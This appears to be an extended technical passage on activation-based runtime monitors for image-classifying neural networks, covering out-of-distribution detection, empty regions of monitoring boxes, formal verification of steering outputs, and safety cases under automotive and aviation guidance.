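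With this change, the system learned 42 road signs instead of 37, at the same precision of 67 percent. Precision rose by one percentage point on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In separate tests without online learning, the monitor usually caught more novel inputs. False alarms became rarer on MNIST but sometimes more frequent on the other two datasets. As with the retrained object detectors, the drawback is that the network itself has to be changed.

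### Loosening only as far as the evidence allows

Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, address the risk of excessive loosening directly. Their system starts by sending every input to an expert. It then loosens the threshold only as far as it can while keeping an upper bound on the miss rate below a limit, such as 5 percent. (They call a miss a false positive.)

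To estimate the miss rate, the expert also labels a random share of the accepted inputs. If this share is 20 percent, each novel input found there counts as five. Suppose the expert confirms 100 novel inputs among the flagged ones and finds two in the random sample. The system has missed an estimated 10 of 110 novel inputs, or 9 percent. Without the random sample, it would have recorded no misses. The method works with any score, so an engineer could combine it with the distance monitor.

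However, the guarantee requires many confirmed novel inputs. With 100 candidate thresholds, a limit of 5 percent and 95 percent confidence, the formula requires about 15,500 before the expert can stop checking everything. The experiments use a smaller safety margin with tuned constants. The guarantee also assumes that the kind of novelty doesn't change.

*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) updates the score as well as the threshold. The score comes from a small network that takes the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 as input and learns from the confirmed novel inputs. In tests on CIFAR-10, the miss rate stayed below 5 percent while the type of novel input did not change. Starting from the energy score, the system eventually accepted over 40 percent more familiar images than one that adapted only the threshold.

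The miss rate temporarily exceeded the limit when the novel images changed from ones very different from CIFAR-10 to similar ones. Yamada and colleagues also assume correct labels, and their guarantee covers a more cautious variant than the one they tested.

### Keeping the network up to date

*Learning After Model Deployment* (2025), which covers the same cycle of detecting, labelling and learning, treats novelty detection as a task that has to change as the network learns more classes. One reason is that retraining can greatly alter the hidden values a detector uses, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (2025) points out. An activation monitor then needs a new record, so the engineer has to keep the training data or collect it again.

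Tematelewo (2024), in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, tested the whole cycle on wildlife photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. The novelties included new species, new activities, and conditions such as night and fog. The system began requesting labels only when the novelty scores of the latest 40 images differed statistically from those of the first 300. This avoids many label requests for familiar images, but a few isolated novelties might not change the scores enough to trigger any.

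After that point, the system could request labels for half of the images. Updating the classifier after every batch of ten images would have taken too much computation, so Tematelewo collected all the labels before retraining. The system did better than one without novelty detection on many kinds of novelty, but the gains from retraining were "somewhat disappointing" and the system still needed far too much computation.

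## Can an input be harmful and still pass?

A harmful input can pass the monitor for two reasons. The accepted region contains feature vectors that no training input produced, and the network's output may be wrong for inputs that produce them. Different inputs can also have the same feature vector at the monitored layer, so an unfamiliar input can be indistinguishable from a familiar one there.

The earlier network with n₁ = ReLU(−0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂) and n₂ = ReLU(0.3x₁ + 0.6x₂) illustrates both. The input (0.8, 0.25) gives the vector (0.04, 0.39), which is the empty corner of the box for class A. The network predicts A and the monitor accepts. The next two inputs share a feature vector:

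- (0.7, 0.1) gives n₁ = ReLU(−0.06) = 0 and n₂ = 0.21 + 0.06 = 0.27
- (0.9, 0) gives n₁ = ReLU(−0.18) = 0 and n₂ = 0.27 + 0 = 0.27

The input (0.7, 0.1) is in the training data and (0.9, 0) is not. ReLU turns both negative sums into zero, so the difference is lost. Monitors based on a box, an on/off pattern, a convex hull or a distance all receive the same two numbers for both, so none can distinguish the inputs.

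### Why inputs share feature vectors

Image networks must map many different images to the same feature vector, and a monitor that reads only this vector can't tell those images apart. An MNIST image has 784 pixels of 8 bits each, so there are 2⁶²⁷² possible images. Forty neurons with 32-bit values allow at most 2¹²⁸⁰ feature vectors, so on average at least 2⁴⁹⁹² images share each one. Nearly all of these images look like random noise, however, so the count doesn't show how often a camera would deliver a harmful image that passes.

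Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, studied artificial images that produce nearly the same values as a natural image at one layer of a network. People sorted such images, made for ten vision networks, into 16 categories. When the images were matched at the latest layers, people did little better than guessing, although the networks still put each image in the same class as the original. The study did not test monitors, and a very tight box might reject some of these images because the match is only approximate.

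Ordinary photographs can cause the same problem. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95 percent accuracy. They then showed it photographs of dogs, whose feature vectors almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 53.7 percent, barely better than guessing.

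Li and colleagues also estimated how well any detector could do with a given network's features by training a linear classifier on feature vectors from both known and novel images. Even for the largest network they tested, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect on a difficult set of new classes. A detector with a curved boundary might do better than a linear one, so they go too far in calling this error irreducible, but the dog example shows that the overlap can be severe.

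*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) uses the term "feature collapse" for cases where a network maps novel inputs to the same part of feature space as familiar ones. The paper found no such overlap in an experiment with a regularised feature space, which preserves more of the distances between inputs. But regularising the feature space requires changing how the network is trained.

Training on a narrow subject makes the loss of information worse. A network that sees only X-rays gains nothing from recording that an image is an X-ray, because this is true of every training image. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) proved that a network discards such information completely if it compresses its input as far as the task allows. Real networks compress less than that, so the theorem describes an extreme case. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes a related effect,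 in which the variation within each class vanishes from the features during training. This would make the boxes smaller, but it can also remove the details that distinguish a novel input.

### Finding the empty corners

In high dimensions, most of a box's volume lies towards its corners. Cheng and colleagues (2022) developed a way to find the corners that are far from all training data. They mark off a strip of width δ at each end of each neuron's interval. Choosing one of the two strips for every neuron defines a corner, which contains all vectors whose values lie in the chosen strips.

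With d neurons, a box has 2ᵈ corners, so a monitor with k boxes has k·2ᵈ corners. If the strips don't overlap, each feature vector lies in at most one corner of a given box, so n training inputs can occupy at most n of its corners. A box on 40 neurons has about 1.1 trillion corners, so with 60,000 MNIST training images, more than 99.99999 percent of them are empty.

No program could check these one at a time, but a BDD can represent them all at once. Cheng and colleagues give each neuron's value a short code. With three bits, 000 stands for the lower strip, 001 and 011 for the two halves of the middle, and 111 for the upper strip. Neighbouring intervals differ in one bit, so the Hamming distance between two codes is how many intervals apart the values are. The two-bit codes described earlier lack this property.

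The search has four steps:

1. Encode all the training vectors and store the codes in a BDD.
2. Build a second BDD for all corners, meaning all codes in which each neuron has either 000 or 111. The number of operations grows only in proportion to the length of the code.
3. Remove the training codes from this set, which leaves the empty corners.
4. Enlarge the set of training codes to include everything within Hamming distance Δ, as for a comfort zone, and remove these codes too.

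Their example has two neurons, three bits per neuron and Δ = 1:

| Corner | Nearest training code | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000000 | 000000 | 0 | occupied |
| 111111 | 111111 | 0 | occupied |
| 111000 | 011000 | 1 | empty, but dropped because data is close |
| 000111 | 011111 | 2 | empty and kept |

If the monitor has several boxes, a corner of one box can lie well inside another. The program discards such corners, since they are not at the edge of the accepted region.

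### High confidence without any data

Cheng and colleagues applied the search to monitors on the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and a road-sign network. For each network, they drew ten random points from each of 1,000 empty corners. They fed these points directly into the rest of the network, so they needed no images.

The MNIST network was highly confident at many of these corners, although they were more than three bits from all training data. The monitor would accept an input that landed there, and a check on softmax confidence often would too.

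Their repair retrains only the layers after the watched one. The training set contains the recorded feature vectors with their correct labels, plus the points from the empty corners with a target of 10 percent for each digit. Afterwards, the network's confidence at these corners was about 10 percent. Accuracy on the test images rose from 98.8 to 98.84 percent, a difference of about four images in 10,000. On the training images it fell from 99.34 to 99.24 percent.

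The monitor stays valid because the layers that produce the feature vectors haven't changed. Every input still gives the same vector, and the box still contains all the recorded ones. A monitor with separate boxes for each class needs one more check. Retraining can change the predicted class of a few inputs, and the monitor would then compare their vectors with a different class's box.

The monitor still doesn't warn about the corners after the repair, so the system also has to check the softmax confidence and reject answers when it is low. Henzinger and colleagues found no clear benefit from adding a softmax threshold to their boxes, but they had not retrained the network to be uncertain in empty regions.

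The reported success also concerns only 1,000 corners out of about a trillion, and the network had trained on those same 1,000. It could not be uncertain at every one of the trillion. In the MNIST network, only the output layer follows the watched layer. A linear output layer's raw outputs at any point in the box are a weighted average of its outputs at the corners, so if the ten outputs were about equal at every corner, they would be about equal for ordinary digits too, and the network could no longer classify them. Retraining several later layers would avoid this limit, but the monitor would then have to watch an earlier layer.

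The repair also cannot help with inputs that share a feature vector with familiar ones, because the retrained layers receive the same numbers for both.

Outlier exposure, a similar technique, trains the whole network to be uncertain on a chosen set of unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues found that it improved a CIFAR-10 network's detection of most new classes, but not of handwritten digits, which differ greatly from the photographs used as outliers. It also lowered accuracy by over 10 percent on images of known classes under changed conditions. The corner study reports accuracy only on ordinary images, so it could have missed a similar side effect.

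### Smaller boxes and earlier layers

*Hack The Box* (2021) reported that box monitors accepted inputs designed to deceive them. A low miss rate on ordinary novel inputs is therefore weak evidence that a monitor will stop an attacker. A defence has to address both the empty space inside the boxes and harmful inputs that share feature vectors with safe ones.

Smaller boxes reduce the empty space. The corner study suggests using the empty corners it finds to decide where to split a box. Splitting a box in two doubles the number of corners, but each covers less space that is far from the data. Smaller boxes also cause more false alarms. Robust monitors instead enlarge the region, which limits false alarms but cannot reduce misses.

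Outliers limit how tight a box can be. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that some extreme training vectors lie farther from the rest of the training data than similar-looking novel inputs do. A box that must contain such a vector may also contain the novel inputs.

When a new input has the same feature vector as a familiar one, monitoring more layers can help only if the added layers come earlier, since later layers will also produce the same values for both inputs. The artificial images studied by Feather and colleagues generally differed from the originals in earlier layers. If every layer must accept an input, an earlier monitor could therefore reject one that the later monitor cannot distinguish from a familiar input.

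Some images must still share a feature vector, because the MNIST network's 160-neuron layer allows at most 2⁵¹²⁰ vectors, far fewer than the number of possible images.

### A second detector with other information

Henzinger and colleagues suggest running another novelty detector in parallel to catch inputs that fall inside the boxes. The second detector helps most if it uses different features. Li and colleagues found no consistent improvement from combining a distance score with softmax confidence from the same network. If the network represents a dog as a cat, both scores will be misleading because both depend on that representation.

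Yang and colleagues tested a detector that takes its features from DINOv2, a separate network pretrained on a wide range of images, which they left unchanged. An input passes this detector if its DINOv2 features are close enough to those of the training images, with the threshold set to accept 99 percent of those images. A second detector then checks the classifier's own features.

The experiment used ten image collections, each limited to one subject, such as tissue samples, satellite images or playing cards. The table gives the average AUROC for a ResNet-50 classifier, with nearest-neighbour distance as the score.

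| Features used | Images of other subjects | New classes of the same subject |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 91.1% | 76.1% |
| DINOv2 | 99.6% | 65.1% |
| Both, one after the other | 99.2% | 75.8% |

The combination made it much easier to detect foreign images, such as a chest X-ray sent to a tissue classifier. It did not improve detection of new classes of the same subject, because DINOv2 also represents them much like the familiar ones. On an eleventh collection, of rocks, outliers such as a photograph of a marble countertop loosened the threshold so much that the filter helped little.

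Simple checks can also catch failures that detectors based on hidden values miss. *In or Out?* (2023) found that many novelty detectors had trouble with plain black, white or grey images, which a broken or covered camera could produce. A check on brightness and contrast would catch these. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* notes that such checks detect sensor defects well but not new classes. A second sensor, such as a laser scanner, can confirm that there is an object ahead, but its signal may not be enough to confirm what kind of object it is.

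### Proving that no input can reach a corner

An empty corner is harmless if no input can produce its feature vectors. Testing cannot establish this, since failing to find such an input doesn't prove that none exists. Cheng and colleagues note that only formal verification can settle the question.

In the earlier network, n₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and n₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂), with inputs between 0 and 1. Whenever n₂ is positive, 2n₂ = 2x₁ − 6x₂, which is at most 2x₁ − x₂. So n₁ is always at least 2n₂, and no input can reach a corner where n₁ is near 0 and n₂ is near 0.3. In a larger layer, a proof like this that rules out one combination of low and high values for two neurons eliminates a quarter of a box's corners.

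Interval propagation doesn't exclude the corner, because it gives ranges of [0, 2] for n₁ and [0, 1] for n₂. The exact star set method does exclude it, but it quickly becomes impractical for an image network if the proof must cover all possible images. Restricting the proof to small changes to the training images makes it easier, but the proof then doesn't cover unfamiliar objects or attackers who make larger changes.

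## What does a silent monitor prove about safety?

When a box monitor stays silent, the input's feature vector lies in the box, but the network may still give a harmful answer for that vector. An engineer can exclude some harmful answers by proving that no vector in the box leads to them. Cheng and colleagues introduced these boxes for this purpose in 2019 with their Audi steering network.

### A proof that starts at the watched layer

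Let B be the box, g the part of the network after the watched layer, and U a set of unsafe outputs. The 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues states the verification problem as a search for a counterexample:

Is there a vector v with m₁ ≤ v₁ ≤ M₁, …, m_d ≤ v_d ≤ M_d, for which g(v) is in U?

Here mᵢ and Mᵢ are the lower and upper bounds of neuron i. If a program called a verifier proves that no such vector exists, every vector in the box gives an output outside U. In this assume-guarantee reasoning, the proof guarantees a safe output assuming the vector is in the box, and the monitor checks this assumption for each input.

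Starting at a late layer makes the proof much smaller. In an exact proof, such as one that uses exact star sets, the number of cases can double with every ReLU neuron that may be on or off. An image network can have millions of neurons, but only a few come after a late watched layer. If only a linear output layer follows, there are no cases to distinguish, and the largest output comes from setting each neuron with a positive weight to its upper bound and each neuron with a negative weight to its lower bound.

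Starting verification at a later layer also avoids having to describe realistic images in terms of pixels. Cheng and colleagues report that when verification starts from all possible pixel values, the verifier always finds counterexamples, such as images without texture, which experts dismiss because no camera would produce them. A box around the training data excludes many of these images.

The engineer could instead calculate bounds on the watched neurons that hold for every possible input. A proof from those bounds would need no monitor, but the bounds are often too loose for the proof to succeed. Bounds taken from training data are tighter, but new inputs can violate them, so a proof that relies on them holds only when the monitor finds no violation.

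### How wide can the box be?

Suppose two watched neurons have the ranges v₁ in [0, 1] and v₂ in [0, 0.5], the output is 2v₁ − v₂, and any output above 2.2 is unsafe. The largest output is 2, at v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0, so the proof succeeds. The table shows what happens if the engineer widens the range of v₁ to reduce false alarms.

| Range of v₁ | Additional condition | Largest output | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
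| [0, 1] | none | 2.0 | succeeds |
| [0, 1.1] | none | 2.2 | succeeds, with nothing to spare |
| [0, 1.2] | none | 2.4 | fails |
| [0, 1.2] | v₁ − v₂ ≤ 0.9 | 2.1 | succeeds |

The third proof fails because of the vector (1.2, 0), so the engineer can no longer rule out an unsafe output. The network may still be safe, since it's possible that no image produces this vector.

In the last row, the engineer has also recorded that v₁ never exceeded v₂ by more than 0.9 in the training data. The output equals v₁ + (v₁ − v₂), so it is at most 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.1. Cheng and colleagues found that plain boxes were often too coarse to prove anything meaningful, so in some cases they also recorded the smallest and largest difference between each pair of neighbouring neurons in the layer.

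For 40 neurons, bounding the differences between neighbouring neurons adds 39 differences, whereas an octagon needs bounds for all 780 pairs. But the order of neurons in a fully connected layer is arbitrary, so the neurons whose relationship matters for the proof may not be neighbours. The monitor also has to check every additional condition at runtime.

### The Audi experiment

The Audi network takes a camera image and computes the next point the car should drive to and the direction it should face there. It is a hot standby, meaning it runs alongside the main system and can take over immediately. Cheng and colleagues recorded its neuron values on images from one segment of the German A9 motorway, taken in varying weather and different lanes.

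They wanted to prove statements such as "if the road bends to the right, the network never suggests steering to the far left". The first half is hard to express formally because nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a right-hand bend. So they trained a second, small network, the input property characterizer, on images that people had labelled. It takes the neuron values at the watched layer and outputs 1 if it detects a right-hand bend. The verifier then searches the box for a vector that makes the characterizer output 1 and leads to an unsafe steering suggestion.

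The verifier proved that the network never suggests steering to the far left in a right-hand bend, provided that the vector is in the recorded region and the characterizer recognises the bend. It could not prove that the network never suggests driving straight on in such a bend, a smaller error that could also take the car off the road. Cheng and colleagues suspect that this is mainly due to limitations of the network. The paper does not report computing times or how often the monitor warned.

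The proof also depends on the characterizer. If it fails to recognise a bend, the proof does not cover the steering suggestion for that image. Cheng and colleagues call the probability of this case γ and conclude that the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ, provided the network's outputs are safe for all the data used to train the characterizer.

The probability 1 − γ can be high even when the characterizer misses many bends. Suppose 5 percent of images show a right-hand bend, and the characterizer misses one in five of them. Then γ is 1 percent and the guarantee appears to hold with 99 percent probability, although the proof leaves out 20 percent of the bends. The engineer also has to estimate γ from a sample of images, so the estimate may be wrong for other roads.

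The characterizer and the steering network read the same features, so they may fail together. If the earlier layers represent a bend as a straight road, the steering network may suggest driving straight on, and the characterizer may report no bend.

The characterizer did not work for some properties. When Cheng and colleagues trained one to recognise traffic in adjacent lanes, it did little better than chance. They explain that the network had probably discarded information about that traffic before the monitored layer, because choosing a direction didn't require it.

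### What the proof covers

Without a characterizer, the monitor's silence on any input proves that the network's output for that input is not in U. This requires no assumption about how likely different inputs are, so it holds in fog, for a photograph of a shoe and for an image designed by an attacker. An attacker can keep the monitor silent by finding an image in an empty corner of the box, but that image cannot also make the network produce an output in U.

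The statement assumes that the deployed system computes the same functions that the verifier analysed, including rounding. The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues leaves hardware faults to established safety engineering, such as the automotive standard ISO 26262.

An output outside U can still be wrong. In the example, the network may output 2 when the correct output is 0.5, and the monitor will stay silent because 2 is below the limit. The engineer can't solve this by defining U as the set of all wrong outputs, because whether an output is wrong depends on the scene, and different scenes can produce the same feature vector.

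Silence also doesn't prove that the vehicle is within its operational design domain (ODD). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes several kinds of gap, using the example of a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training data may contain too few examples. The network may also have failed to learn a sign because of how the engineers set up the training. Any of these signs could produce a vector inside the box, and the monitor would then stay silent.

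Finally, the proof concerns one input at a time. A car can leave its lane through a series of steering commands that are each within the limit. Proving that it stays in its lane requires a closed-loop analysis, which includes how the car responds to each command and what its sensors then measure.

Such an analysis rests on further assumptions, and a box monitor would check at most one of them. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) write the conditions for verified safety as a logical formula and use it to combine the confidence values from separate monitors. In two case studies, the combined confidence was better calibrated than that of the individual monitors, and it predicted safety violations. But it is a probability estimate, so it lacks the certainty of the box proof.

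### What happens after a warning

The proof guarantees that either the monitor warns or the output avoids U. A warning means the output may be unsafe, so the system has to withhold each output until the check is complete and do something else if the monitor warns. Cheng suggests switching to reduced functionality or driving more cautiously. Hodge and colleagues also mention calling a human operator. The engineer has to show that the chosen response is safe in the situations where warnings occur.

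This can be difficult for a backup such as the Audi network. If the main system has failed and the monitor then rejects the backup's output, the car needs a third option, such as stopping in its lane, which has its own risks on a motorway.

False alarms can therefore make a system less safe as well as less available. Suppose errors by a car's network cause one accident in 100,000 hours of driving, and a monitor would prevent half of these accidents. Every warning triggers an emergency stop, and one stop in a million causes an accident. The robust race-track monitor's rate, calculated earlier, was 45 false alarms an hour. At that rate, 100,000 hours of driving would include 4.5 million emergency stops, which would cause 4.5 accidents on average, while the monitor would prevent only 0.5. With these invented figures, the monitor reduces accidents only if it raises fewer than five false alarms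 an hour. A milder response, such as briefly relying on a second sensor, would allow more false alarms.

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* proposes a statistical guarantee with two levels. The first concerns the monitor's confidence when it classifies an input as safe or unsafe, and the second concerns the probability that it can classify a future input with confidence. The second level makes the loss of availability explicit, while the assume-guarantee proof includes no such figure.

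### When the proof has to be repeated

The proof depends on the box B and the later layers g. Shrinking the box can't invalidate the proof, because every vector in the smaller box was also in the original. An engineer can therefore replace a verified box with several smaller boxes inside it without a new proof. Widening the box requires a new proof, whether an engineer does it by hand or a program does it after false alarms.

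Retraining the layers after the watched one changes g, so it requires a new proof. If the engineer retrains only the earlier layers, the old proof remains valid for the old box. But the monitor needs a new record, and the new box needs its own proof unless it lies inside the old one. Any characterizer also needs retraining, since its inputs have changed.

Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, look for ways to reuse parts of the old proof. In their example, a network has two inputs between −1 and 1, and the proof relies on a neuron n₄ in the second layer staying between 0 and 12. The engineer then raises the upper limit of both inputs to 1.1:

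1. Interval propagation gives n₄ a new upper bound of 12.4, so the old proof no longer seems to apply.
2. An exact calculation for the first two layers shows that n₄ never exceeds 6.2.
3. Since 6.2 is below 12, the old proof still covers everything after the second layer.

Another method uses a Lipschitz constant ℓ, which limits how fast the output can change. If two inputs are at most κ apart, their outputs differ by at most ℓκ. Suppose ℓ is 100, every added input is within 0.02 of an old one, and the old proof shows that the output lies between 1 and 8. The output then lies between −1 and 10. If the safe range is −10 to 10, the engineer needs no further proof.

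If retraining has changed the weights slightly, the verifier can check each layer separately. It tests whether inputs within the layer's old input bounds still produce outputs within its old output bounds, and these tests can run in parallel. Cheng and Yan tried their methods on a 1:10 scale vehicle that follows a lane by camera. In the best case, proving safety again took 0.16 percent of the original time. These shortcuts are sufficient but not necessary conditions for safety, so if they fail, the network may still be safe, but the engineer has to find another proof.

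*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically (2025)* presents a monitor for neural controllers that have a certificate, a function whose properties imply that the controlled system stays safe. The monitor verifies these properties at runtime, only in the regions of states that the system encounters, rather than proving them for all states in advance. In a satellite rendezvous case study, this added minimal overhead. The method needs to observe the system's state, so it doesn't transfer directly to a network that has to infer the state from an image.

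### Do sound warnings make certification easier?

Advocates of activation monitors in safety-critical systems often cite their soundness. In 2018, Cheng and colleagues argued that the "sure guarantee" behind every warning makes the monitor easier to certify. Cheng later described soundness as a clear argument for homologation, the official approval of a vehicle type.

An assessor can plausibly verify the monitor as a piece of software. A box monitor for 40 neurons makes at most 80 comparisons, and the assessor can check that the program makes them correctly without assuming anything about the distribution of the neuron values.

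But soundness in this sense means only that the monitor's warnings are correct about the recorded activation patterns, not that they identify dangerous outputs. Even a monitor that never warns is sound, because it gives no warnings that could be wrong. For safety, the cases where the monitor gives no warning matter more, and soundness alone does not ensure that the outputs it lets through are safe.

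The assume-guarantee proof provides this assurance for one set of unsafe outputs, U, so it supports certification much better than sound warnings do. The engineer still has to show that the outputs in U correspond to a real danger. Dario and colleagues see this difficulty as a general weakness of rules about neuron values, which they call "opaque and uninformative from a system safety perspective". A limit on the steering angle is easier to justify than a limit on neuron 17, because an expert can explain what happens when a car exceeds the steering limit.

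### The monitor in a safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Hodge and colleagues describe how engineers derive safety requirements for each component from the dangers to the whole system. The table below outlines the argument for a steering network with a verified box.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Steering beyond a certain angle is dangerous | analysis of the vehicle and the road |
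| No vector in the box leads to such an angle | the verifier's proof |
| The monitor detects every vector outside the box | inspection and tests of its code |
| The car remains safe after a warning | tests of the fallback |
| Warnings are rare enough | trials under operating conditions |
| Steering within the limit is correct often enough | tests of the network and other safeguards |

The proof establishes only the second claim. The last claim is probably the hardest to support, and neither the proof nor the monitor's silence provides much evidence for it.

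Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat a detector's accuracy or recall as a measure of safety. A component that works 99 percent of the time can still cause serious accidents in the remaining 1 percent. They recommend setting measurable requirements for the detector, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate. Testing whether a detector meets these requirements takes examples of unfamiliar inputs, which the box proof doesn't need.

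They also point out that engineers have to maintain the safety case for as long as the system is in use. If a monitor's warnings lead to retraining, the engineers have to update the safety case, including the description of the ODD where necessary.

Guidance from aviation and automotive bodies supports monitoring in general. According to Cheng and Yan, the automotive guidelines ISO TR 4804 and UL 4600 suggest monitoring abnormal cases in operation, immediately or by analysing recorded data later. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) asks for evidence that an AI system works safely "within its declared operational domain", with a clear link to the safety assessment of the aircraft or service. It also asks how developers will detect drifting data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. An activation monitor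 could help with this, but the paper doesn't prescribe any particular kind of monitor.

EASA also stresses that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". The human needs a realistic role, with suitable alerts, training and ways to override the system. A monitor that warns a pilot seconds before touchdown may not leave enough time for a considered decision. The problem is more pressing for the "advanced automation" covered by EASA's June draft guidance (EASA, 2026), because the human user may be remote or absent. The system then needs an automatic fallback.

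These rules are still developing. The consultation on the June draft ran until August 12, 2026, and EASA's detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act are also still proposals. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation (2026)* notes that EASA's framework sets high-level objectives but gives little guidance on how to turn assumptions about operation into evidence about a neural network.

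According to Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), of the German Aerospace Center, EASA's guidelines ask developers to demonstrate complete coverage of the ODD, with no critical gaps, but existing methods struggle to do this when conditions can vary in many ways. Warnings from an activation monitor can reveal gaps if engineers record them and find that the conditions that triggered them were within the ODD. However, a long period without warnings doesn't prove that there are no gaps.
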